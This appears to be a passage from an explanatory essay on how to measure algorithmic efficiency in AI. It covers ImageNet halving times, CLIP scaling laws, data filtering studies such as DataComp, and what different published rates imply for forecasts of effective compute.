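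Their explanation is that a convolutional network has useful assumptions about images built in, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. A transformer has to learn most of this from examples, and 1.28 million images are not enough. The table compares Vision Transformers with BiT-L, a very wide ResNet. VTAB is a set of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training examples each.

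| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet, fine-tuned | VTAB average | Pretraining time (TPUv3 core-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 85.3 | 72.7 | 230 |
| ViT-L/16 | JFT-300M | 87.8 | 76.3 | 680 |
| ViT-H/14 | JFT-300M | 88.6 | 77.6 | 2,500 |
| BiT-L | JFT-300M | 87.5 | 76.3 | 9,900 |

When trained on JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 matched or slightly beat BiT-L with about one-fifteenth of the chip time. A design that had looked worse on ImageNet was therefore much more efficient on a dataset over 200 times as large. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that the training schedule and optimiser also affect such comparisons, so the architecture may not account for the whole saving.

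The ResNet turned out to be a weak convolutional baseline. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets on the 4 billion labelled images of JFT-4B. NFNets are purely convolutional networks from about the same time as the Vision Transformer. The largest one reached 90.3% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The team estimated that ViT-g/14, which had scored 90.2% after pretraining on the slightly smaller JFT-3B, would need 120,000 core-hours on the same chips. The best NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%, so web-scale pretraining helped convolutional networks a great deal too.

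The NFNet experiments show that a ranking by training time can depend on the hardware and the dataset used for evaluation. The NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, Smith and colleagues put the same run at "250" core-hours, evidently meaning 250,000, which is more than the 210,000 that ViT-g/14 took. The networks with the lowest error on JFT-4B also did not always score highest on ImageNet after fine-tuning. For a given budget, slightly larger networks trained for slightly fewer epochs did better after fine-tuning.

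*CoAtNet* (2021) combines convolution with the attention layers of a transformer, and its efficiency advantage over NFNet grew with the amount of training data. On ImageNet alone, CoAtNet-3 scored 85.8% with 107 billion operations per image, and NFNet-F3 scored 85.7% with 115 billion. On JFT-300M, CoAtNet-4 nearly matched the larger NFNet-F4+ with half the training time. The two comparisons use different units and network sizes, so they don't show exactly how much the advantage grew, but a test limited to ImageNet would have shown roughly a tie.

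### Error as a power of compute

If two datasets or algorithms differed only by a constant factor in efficiency, one number could still summarise the difference. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, found that they often don't. They trained CLIP models of several sizes on LAION data, varied the number of pairs, and fitted a power law to the best model at each level of compute:

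*E = β × C^α*

Here *E* is the error rate, *C* is training compute, and *α* is a negative exponent. Halving the error requires 2^(−1/α) times as much compute, so a small change in the exponent greatly changes the compute needed. The paper then fits the same formula to OpenAI's three comparable CLIP models, which have the same architectures and nearly the same training recipe but were trained on OpenAI's private data.

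| Task | Exponent, LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI data | Compute to halve error, LAION | Compute to halve error, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | −0.11 | −0.16 | 550-fold | 76-fold |
| Shifted versions of ImageNet | −0.13 | −0.24 | 210-fold | 18-fold |
| Finding images by caption, COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 5,800-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Finding images by caption, Flickr30K | −0.19 | −0.10 | 38-fold | 1,000-fold |

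Performance improved more steeply with OpenAI's data on classification and with LAION's on retrieval. The last two columns extrapolate from the exponents far beyond the range anyone tested, so only their direction is informative. The OpenAI exponents are also based on only three models.

A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 75.2% on ImageNet, almost level with the 75.5% of OpenAI's version, but it found the right COCO image among its first five results 71.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from how each dataset was assembled. OpenAI's queries may have favoured pictures like ImageNet's, while LAION kept pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as a good match, which resembles the retrieval task. Varying the batch size, the main difference between the two recipes, changed accuracy by at most half a point.

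An invented example shows how such exponents affect an efficiency figure. Suppose recipes A and B have the same error at the same starting compute, on both classification and retrieval. A's error falls as compute to the power −0.10 on classification and −0.15 on retrieval. B's exponents are −0.15 on classification and −0.10 on retrieval.

| Recipe | Compute to halve classification error | Compute to halve retrieval error |
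|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024-fold | 102-fold |
| B | 102-fold | 1,024-fold |

B needs about a tenth as much compute as A to halve the classification error, but about 10 times as much to halve the retrieval error. Measuring only one task would misrepresent the change on the other, and averaging the two would show no change, which is wrong for both.

The gain also depends on the target error. To cut the classification error by a tenth, A needs 2.9 times its starting compute and B needs 2.0 times, a 1.4-fold advantage for B. B's advantage is about 100-fold when the error is cut to a quarter of its starting value. An advance that acts like extra compute changes only *β*, so it saves the same factor of compute at every target. A halving time for compute makes the most sense for such advances.

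### Data and compute as bottlenecks for each other

A larger dataset helps only if the model trains long enough to benefit from it. When Cherti and colleagues enlarged the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, their two smaller networks did not improve, and sometimes got worse, when training processed only 3 or 13 billion pairs. At 34 billion, the larger dataset was clearly better. Longer training also helps only if there is enough data. Increasing the number of pairs processed from 13 to 34 billion barely improved ViT-L/14 on the 400-million-pair dataset, but clearly improved it on the 2-billion-pair one.

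Algorithms can change places with the compute budget too. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained 15 sizes of network at up to 11 training lengths. They compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a method that learns to write captions as well as to match them with images. Their formula adds a floor, *E₀*, that no amount of compute can remove, and a small offset *B* for very short runs:

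*E = A × (C + B)^α + E₀*

Solving the fitted curves for ImageNet gives the compute each method needs to reach the same error. At about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, MaMMUT needs 1.4 times as much compute as CLIP. At about 10²⁰, the two are level. At 2 × 10²¹, roughly the size of a full ViT-L/14 run, CLIP needs 2.8 times as much as MaMMUT. For semantic segmentation after fine-tuning, MaMMUT overtook CLIP at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a hundredth of the compute it took on ImageNet.

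The floors also limit what can be compared. CLIP's fitted error floor on DataComp data is 11.1% for ImageNet and 21.6% for COCO retrieval. A ViT-L/14 trained on that data has a retrieval error of about 30%. Half of that is below the floor, so by this fit no amount of compute would halve the error, whereas under the simpler power law a large but finite amount would.

Forecasts from these curves were accurate for CLIP and less so for MaMMUT. The fit predicted 79.6% on ImageNet for the DataComp ViT-L/14 model, which scored 79.2%. For MaMMUT it predicted 82.0%, and the model scored 80.3%. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the larger error to repeated data, since the run passed through its 1.4 billion pairs about nine times and the fit assumed mostly fresh ones.

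They also retested SigLIP, which uses the same yes-or-no loss as SigLIP 2. Trained on the same DataComp data as CLIP, it scaled no better, and possibly slightly worse. The published SigLIP models were trained on a larger private dataset, so some of the advantage researchers had credited to the algorithm probably came from the data.

### Choosing data as an efficiency gain

DataComp (Gadre et al.) reverses the ImageNet measure by fixing the network, the training code and the compute, and letting contestants change only the data. In the main track, contestants select from a pool of image-text pairs taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and a run takes from 4 GPU-hours at the smallest size to 40,000 at the largest. Training always processes as many pairs as the pool contains, so a contestant who keeps a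 tenth of the pool trains on each pair ten times. The resulting CLIP model is evaluated on 38 zero-shot classification and retrieval tests.

Gadre and colleagues tried several simple filters. One uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its picture and keeps the top 30%. Another groups the pictures by visual similarity and keeps the groups that contain the nearest matches to ImageNet's training images. The table shows results for the largest pool.

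| Filter | Pairs kept (billions) | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's rule (English, good CLIP match) | 1.3 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score and similar to ImageNet | 1.4 | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The combined filter, which produced the DataComp-1B dataset, added 6.9 points on ImageNet over no filter, with no change in the algorithm or the training compute. Random subsets of the pool never beat the whole pool, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept, not from having fewer of them. The gain was larger on ImageNet than on the other tasks, as expected from a filter that selects images like ImageNet's, and LAION's rule did better on retrieval. Across all the DataComp models, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the average over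 the 38 tasks, but its correlation with individual tasks varied widely and was sometimes negative.

The DataComp ViT-L/14 beat a ViT-g/14 trained on LAION-2B with nine times as much compute. That saving is about as large as the one Hernandez and Brown reported over four years for reaching ResNet-50's accuracy, but the ImageNet rule would exclude it.

The ninefold saving leaves out the compute used for filtering. Scoring 12.8 billion pairs with a ViT-L/14 takes as many forward passes as the training run, and forward passes account for about a third of a training run's operations. The scoring model also needed its own full training run. A developer who had to do all of this would use about 2.3 times the compute of the training run alone, and the saving would drop to about fourfold. A developer who downloads the filtered dataset gets the full ninefold saving.

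### The best filter depends on the budget

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs but varied the length of training, which the contest keeps fixed. It compared training on the whole pool with training on the 10% that passes a LAION-style filter. When training processed 128 million pairs, the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tasks. When training processed more than about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool was better.

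By that point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and a mediocre new pair taught it more than an excellent one it already knew. They model this with a standard learning curve, *y = a × n^b + d*, where *y* is the error, *n* is the number of pairs processed and *d* is a floor. A more negative *b* means more useful data, and they let *b* shrink towards zero each time a pair repeats:

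*b(k+1) = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)*

A pair that the model has seen *τ* times is half as useful, in this sense, as a new one. The curve explains why the best amount of filtering changes with the length of training. When training ran for 32 million pairs, keeping only the top 10% to 20% by CLIP score worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. When it ran for 640 million, the order reversed.

A filter's efficiency gain therefore depends on how long the model trains. It is large for a short run, shrinks as training continues and can become a loss. Goyal and colleagues expect this reversal to come later for larger pools, because CLIP training compares each picture with many captions and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the pool. That may be why strict filtering still helped at DataComp's largest size.

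Gadre and colleagues found that the ranking of filters was mostly stable across contest sizes, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. The winning combined filter was one exception, reaching only 3.9% on ImageNet at the smallest size, while filtering by CLIP score alone reached 5.1%. Both results are very low, so a small contest is a way to compare filters with little compute but a poor basis for predicting how much compute a filter will save in a full-size run.

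### Filtering since DataComp

Later methods replaced the simple CLIP score with more specialised tests. T-MARS hides any text inside an image before scoring it, because many web images match their captions only by displaying the same words. A data filtering network (DFN) is a CLIP model trained further to pick good pairs. Nezhurina and colleagues found that data chosen by a DFN gave better results than DataComp-1B and LAION data on both ImageNet and COCO retrieval, though they tested it only with up to 300 million pairs processed. The filter had been trained on ImageNet and COCO images, so the two benchmarks influenced which web pairs it kept.

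*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a separately trained quality classifier as the filter. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) notes that most of these methods give each image-caption pair a single score. It instead swaps individual phrases in a caption to test whether the image supports them.

Other developers improve the pairs instead of discarding them. In *HQ-CLIP* (2025), a large vision-language model wrote new captions for about 150 million images, on average four times as long as the originals. A CLIP model trained on them scored 52.5% on COCO retrieval and 77.9% on Flickr, against 51.9% and 77.3% for a model trained on 2 billion pairs chosen by a DFN. The accuracy gain is small, but the dataset is 13 times smaller. A comparison of total compute would also have to include the compute used to write the captions.

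AI agents now do some of this research. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the smallest DataComp pool and let it write a filter, train a model on the result, see the score and try again. Each round took about four hours on one H100 processor. Published savings may leave out the compute used in this kind of repeated search, just as the 44-fold figure leaves out the search that produced EfficientNet.

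Even the "fixed" pool is shrinking, because DataComp distributes web addresses rather than images. The agent experiment could download only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) used the same pool and obtained 11.49 million. Nezhurina and colleagues lost about 30% of both LAION's and the DFN's pairs in the same way. The quality classifier's developers dealt with this by rerunning every rival filter on the 99.6 million pairs they could still download from the 128-million pool. Without such reruns, scores from different years come from different data, which a standard dataset is supposed to prevent.

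### Downstream accuracy levels off

Developers who pretrain on web data usually hope that lower error there will mean lower error everywhere. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected more than 4,800 experiments in which researchers at Google had pretrained vision transformers, ResNets and another design, the MLP-Mixer, on JFT or ImageNet-21k. They tested the frozen features on more than 20 other image recognition tasks, mostly with a few labelled examples per class. Accuracy on the new tasks rose with pretraining accuracy, but for most tasks it levelled off well below 100%. They describe the relation as

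*E(new task) = k × E(pretraining)^a + E₀*

where *k*, *a* and *E₀* depend on both tasks and on the number of labelled examples. *E₀* is the error that would remain if pretraining accuracy were perfect. With invented values of *k* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *E₀* = 10%, lowering the pretraining error from 40% to 20% would cut the error on the new task from 30% to 20%. Lowering it again to 10% would only bring the new task's error down to 15%, and a target of 8% would be out of reach at any level of compute.

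*E₀* depends on more than ambiguous pictures in the new task, because it changed when Abnar and colleagues switched the pretraining dataset or provided more labelled examples. Tasks that levelled off early, such as sorting images of colorectal tissue, often did better with features from the middle of the network than from the last layer. Features near the output become specific to the pretraining labels, and tissue slides have little in common with web photographs.

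Kornblith and colleagues found a straight line between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy on the logit scale. Abnar and colleagues found a curve even on that scale, and attribute the disagreement to the narrower range of accuracies in the earlier study. Their own collection also has a weakness, because different teams ran the experiments for different purposes, often to raise ImageNet scores, and some tasks may not have had the best settings. They checked this with controlled runs that changed only the amount of data, the size of the network or the length of training, and all three moved models along the same curve.

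That last result supports using pretraining accuracy to summarise progress on the tasks that have not levelled off. But training settings could move a model off the curve. For example, penalising large weights more strongly in the network's last layer lowered JFT accuracy but raised accuracy on some other tasks, and the best setting differed from task to task. Among models with similar JFT accuracy, the best model for one task could do much worse on a second task than the best model for that second task.

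### A statistical estimate that mixes both kinds of training

The nine-month halving time for image classification comes from a regression on models that used very different amounts of data. Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 published models with their ImageNet accuracy, year, training compute and number of training images. Some learned only from ImageNet and others from hundreds of millions of web images. They modelled top-1 accuracy *P* as the product of a compute factor and a data factor, each between 0 and 1:

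*logit(P) = logit( σ(C) × σ(D) ) + noise*

*C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)*

*D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)*

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and compute and data are multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so the compute factor is 0.71, the data factor is 0.86, and the predicted accuracy is 61%, close to its reported 63%.

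The year terms represent better algorithms. One more year adds as much to *C* as a 2.8-fold increase in compute, which would double effective compute about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's published figure, 8.95 months, is the average over many resamples of their dataset. The year term for data is small and not statistically significant, so by this estimate algorithms mostly made better use of compute and did little to make up for a lack of images.

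The same equations show why the compute needed for a given accuracy depends on the data. In 2021 the data factor for a network trained on ImageNet alone was 0.876, which caps its accuracy at 87.6% however long it trains. The table gives the cap for larger datasets and the model's estimate of the compute needed for 90% accuracy.

| Training images | Highest possible accuracy in 2021 | Compute needed for 90%, relative to AlexNet |
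|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 87.6% | Not reachable |
| 300 million | 90.9% | About 3 million times |
| 3 billion | 92.0% | About 15,000 times |

These figures are only illustrative. The model's typical error is about one percentage point at this level of accuracy, and near a cap, one point can greatly change the required compute. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the model far outside the range of its data. But the table helps explain why their halving time becomes so short at the highest targets, where the first models to reach the target are getting past a limit and not just saving compute.

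Even the average rate has a wide 95% interval, from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Over the seven years that the 44-fold figure covers, 3.55 months would mean a saving of about 13 million-fold, and 25.4 months would mean about 10-fold. The central estimate gives about 670-fold.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the mixture of training methods. Large web datasets arrived late in the period, along with larger budgets and newer designs, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions that keep the coefficients small, because without them the data coefficients took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resampled datasets. The model also counts all images equally, whether their labels are noisy and automatic or carefully checked, so an improvement in data selection like DataComp's would appear as better algorithms.

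### How the share of progress due to algorithms changes

Erdil and Besiroglu divide the credit for progress from an older model to a newer one among the year, the compute and the data. They change these from the older model's values to the newer model's, one at a time. The gain from each change depends on the order, so they average over all six orders, a method known as Shapley values. The table gives the results for several pairs of models. ResNeXt-101 is a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, and ViT-e is a vision transformer with about 4 billion parameters.

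| From | To | Did the training set grow? | Share due to algorithms | Share due to compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | No | 65% | 35% |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | No | 71% | 29% |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | Yes | 41% | 59% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | Yes | 44% | 56% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | Yes | 25% | 75% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | Yes | 30% | 70% |

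From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms account for about two-thirds of the gain. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L they account for a quarter, which is consistent with BiT-L being a much wider ResNet trained on 300 million images. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. But the split changed in the middle of the period, when developers moved from ImageNet to web data and scale became the main source of improvement. The ImageNet efficiency measure covers only the part of progress whose share was shrinking.

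The model assumes a constant rate of algorithmic improvement, because the dataset has too few early models to estimate a changing one. The shares changed after 2016 because the growth rates of compute and data changed, so they don't show that algorithms improved more slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu's sample also leaves out every network found by automated architecture search, reasoning that they probably scale differently. EfficientNet-b0, the end point of the 44-fold trend, came from such a search, so the two estimates describe partly different sets of models. Hernandez and Brown's series still shows a halving every 15 or 16 months without EfficientNet, so this difference does not explain why their halving time is 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's is nine.

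Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target also can't explain most of the gap, since the regression's halving time is under eight months even near AlexNet's accuracy. The gap more likely comes from the difference in method. Hernandez and Brown counted compute only until a network matched AlexNet, while the regression infers the compute needed at that level from finished models, most of them far more accurate. The 16-month figure is also well inside the regression's interval, so the two estimates may be consistent.

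## Using the ImageNet trend in forecasts

Forecasters use halving times like these to convert better algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra hardware. They call the combined quantity effective compute:

*effective compute = actual training compute × efficiency gain since a base year*

Suppose a developer can use ten times as many training operations as in the base year, and newer algorithms need a quarter as many operations for the same result. Effective compute has then grown 40-fold. A forecaster projects both factors forward and uses the performance of past models to estimate how well a system trained with the projected effective compute would perform.

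### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown multiply their ImageNet efficiency gain by the growth in training compute. OpenAI had earlier estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The ImageNet gain over those six years was 25-fold, which gives a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. Their 44-fold figure doesn't apply to this period because it depends on EfficientNet-b0, which came out in 2019.

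By this estimate, a team that scaled up the models of 2012 to match the largest systems of 2018 would need 7.5 million times the compute of the largest run of 2012. This assumes the team could add compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but no new ideas.

Efficiency contributes about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law would have given about an 8-fold increase over six years, which leaves an increase of some 37,500-fold from bigger budgets and more chips working in parallel. Better algorithms therefore contributed more than better chips, and both contributed far less than spending.

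The weak step is multiplying the growth in training compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain. That gain comes from networks that reached AlexNet's accuracy with roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Hernandez and Brown applied it to the largest runs of 2018, such as the game-playing systems AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, which used far more compute and did not classify photographs.

Hernandez and Brown still thought their estimate of a 25-fold efficiency gain was probably too low. Efficiency in translation had improved 61-fold in three years, which meant the compute required halved about every six months. If that pace had held for all six years, efficiency would have improved about 4,100-fold and effective compute would have grown about 1.2 billion-fold. Efficiency had also improved quickly in Go and Dota 2, and a further threefold gain in Go and fivefold gain in Dota 2 over the next five years would have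 roughly matched the gain in vision.

Their other reason was that the method doesn't count new capabilities, such as AlexNet's advance. Hernandez and Brown suggested that scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing method, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They argued that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold or greater gain in efficiency. A 100-fold gain would raise the 7.5 million to 750 million.

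That argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but nobody can run the experiment that would measure its size. The gap matters in forecasting because people usually want to know when a system will first do something, whereas the ImageNet trend describes how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls.

### What each published rate measures

Other groups have since published faster rates, but for different quantities. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI researchers analysed 231 language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance (how well a model predicts text) halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Their estimate leaves out gains from any training after pretraining.

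A later estimate covers whole models and a wide mix of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, *C*. They then related it to training compute *F*:

*C = k × ln(F) + b*

Here *k* is the return to more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share a training recipe and differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

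That sixfold rate depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama generations give fourfold and fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust. Their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. This estimate counts better data as algorithmic progress, along with the gains of reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems before answering.

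The table shows what each rate implies if it holds for five years. "Inferred" means researchers estimated the compute statistically from published models rather than counting it in matched training runs.

| Estimate | Compute needed to reach | Method | Rate | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy | Counted | Halves every 16 months | 13-fold |
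| Erdil and Besiroglu | A given ImageNet accuracy | Inferred | Halves every 9 months (3.55 to 25.4) | 100-fold (5 to 120,000) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | A given skill at predicting text | Inferred | Halves every 8 months (5 to 14) | 180-fold (20 to 4,100) |
| Ho and colleagues | A given capability across many benchmarks | Inferred | Falls 6-fold a year (1 to 50) | 7,800-fold (1 to 310 million) |

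The central estimates differ by a factor of about 600 after five years. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some exists because one estimate includes data and later stages of training while another excludes them.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That decline reflects cheaper hardware and changes in sellers' margins as well as efficiency gains. A forecaster who used 13 in place of the efficiency gain would count hardware improvements twice, because actual compute already includes them.

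The dollar cost of training on ImageNet can fall much more than the number of operations required. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy fell 10-fold. In the DAWNBench competition, the dollar cost of reaching that accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in cost reflects better algorithms, newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each processor.

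### How the choice of rate changes a forecast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, or about 3,100-fold over five years. If efficiency also doubled every 16 months, as in the ImageNet trend, effective compute would grow 42,000-fold over those five years. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, effective compute would grow 24 million-fold, and it would pass 42,000-fold after little more than three years, nearly two years sooner than at the ImageNet rate.

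Some forecasts are more sensitive still, because they ask whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off accelerating progress without extra hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test:

*r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs*

If *r* is above about 1, each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a larger one, and progress accelerates. Below that, diminishing returns prevent this acceleration. If research inputs hypothetically grew 2.2-fold a year, and both growth rates were measured on a logarithmic scale, *r* would be about 0.7 with the 16-month halving time, 1.2 with nine months and 2.3 with a sixfold yearly gain. The two ImageNet estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, even though they are statistically consistent with each other.

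### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that an algorithm saves the same factor in training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small language models of two designs, the Transformer and the older LSTM, which processes text one step at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

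The paper extrapolates that widening gap to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, its figure for the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023. It estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs, around 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the total gain is under 100-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested whether newer algorithms change how steeply performance improves with scale, but found the effect negligible. The controlled experiments seem to me the better evidence, because compute and algorithms advanced together in the published models and their effects are hard to separate. But the experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, and 10²² FLOPs is far beyond the scale they tested.

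*The* *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes out what is at stake. The usual model is *C = A × T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* training compute. An extreme alternative is

*C = min(A, T) × T*

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose algorithms improve 100-fold while compute grows 10-fold. The usual model gives a 1,000-fold gain, and the alternative gives 100-fold. The paper also offers a milder reading, in which developers produced algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might find other kinds.

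Davidson thinks the resulting error is small when developers compare models only a few months apart. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the 2025 level of compute, the gain might be 2.5-fold. The error grows with the increase in compute between the two measurements.

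EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs is more than a billion times larger. Rankings can change with scale in vision too, as they do between the Vision Transformer and ResNets.

### Algorithms at the frontier in 2026

Recent disclosures from AI companies suggest that algorithms now matter more than the ImageNet rate would imply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how well they predict text before further training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train.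 Compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

Epoch AI's study of language models had credited 60% to 95% of the gains up to 2023 to more compute and data. The two findings cover different periods, and Epoch AI looked only at pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on a combined capability index. A measure of pretraining efficiency would have recorded no progress between them.

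A steady rate is also hard to assume. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The logarithm of the models' perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Compute, data and algorithms all affect perplexity, so this isn't an efficiency trend, and the capability index didn't speed up as much. Still, a forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have missed the change.

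### What the ImageNet rate leaves out

The best argument against using the ImageNet figure is that it holds the training data fixed, and data has improved most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with combinations of model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

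If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a halving every 13 months. The 44-fold total happens to equal the ImageNet figure. The recipes alone would give a halving every 38 months, and an ImageNet-style test with fixed data could detect only the gain from recipes.

Patel and Han warn that this doesn't prove model research mattered little, since much of that research made very large runs possible. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. DataComp's ninefold saving shows that the same omission affects vision.

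The ImageNet target is also old, and researchers have moved on. Hernandez and Brown thought rising investment had probably been important in sustaining the trend. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. They also cited an economics study which found that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress needs growing effort, the rate on an abandoned target should fall even while the field speeds up. A new ImageNet record, or the lack of one, would therefore mostly reflect how many people were still working on the target.

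### The case for a controlled measure

The ImageNet figure's main advantage is that Hernandez and Brown counted operations while holding the images and target accuracy fixed. Regressions on published models have to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of compute budgets that grew at the same time, and their wide intervals show how hard this is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument that correcting for this problem could cut the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 by about a factor of ten. The compute required would then have halved about every 12 months, much closer to ImageNet's 16 months.

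A fixed target also keeps the choice of baseline from changing the measured rate of progress, which can happen when progress is measured at ever larger scales. The same paper gives the example of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which run only part of the network for each input. As their training runs grow, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. On ImageNet, every network has to reach the same accuracy, so ShuffleNet v2's gain over AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0's gain over ShuffleNet v2 multiply to EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold gain over AlexNet.

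The ImageNet rate also looks reasonable compared with that of language models trained at a similar scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts their total gain in very small runs at about 76-fold from 2012 to 2023, or a halving every 21 months, including an estimated threefold gain from data. The nine-month halving time estimated by regression for ImageNet is close to the eight-month estimate for language, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both studies and used similar methods.

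Long trends in other kinds of software make steady exponential improvement more plausible. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with hardware held fixed. The head of one of the companies that made the solvers designed the benchmark, so he had a reason to show fast progress. Hernandez and Brown also cite a review of fields including chess, Go and physics simulation, where algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware did.

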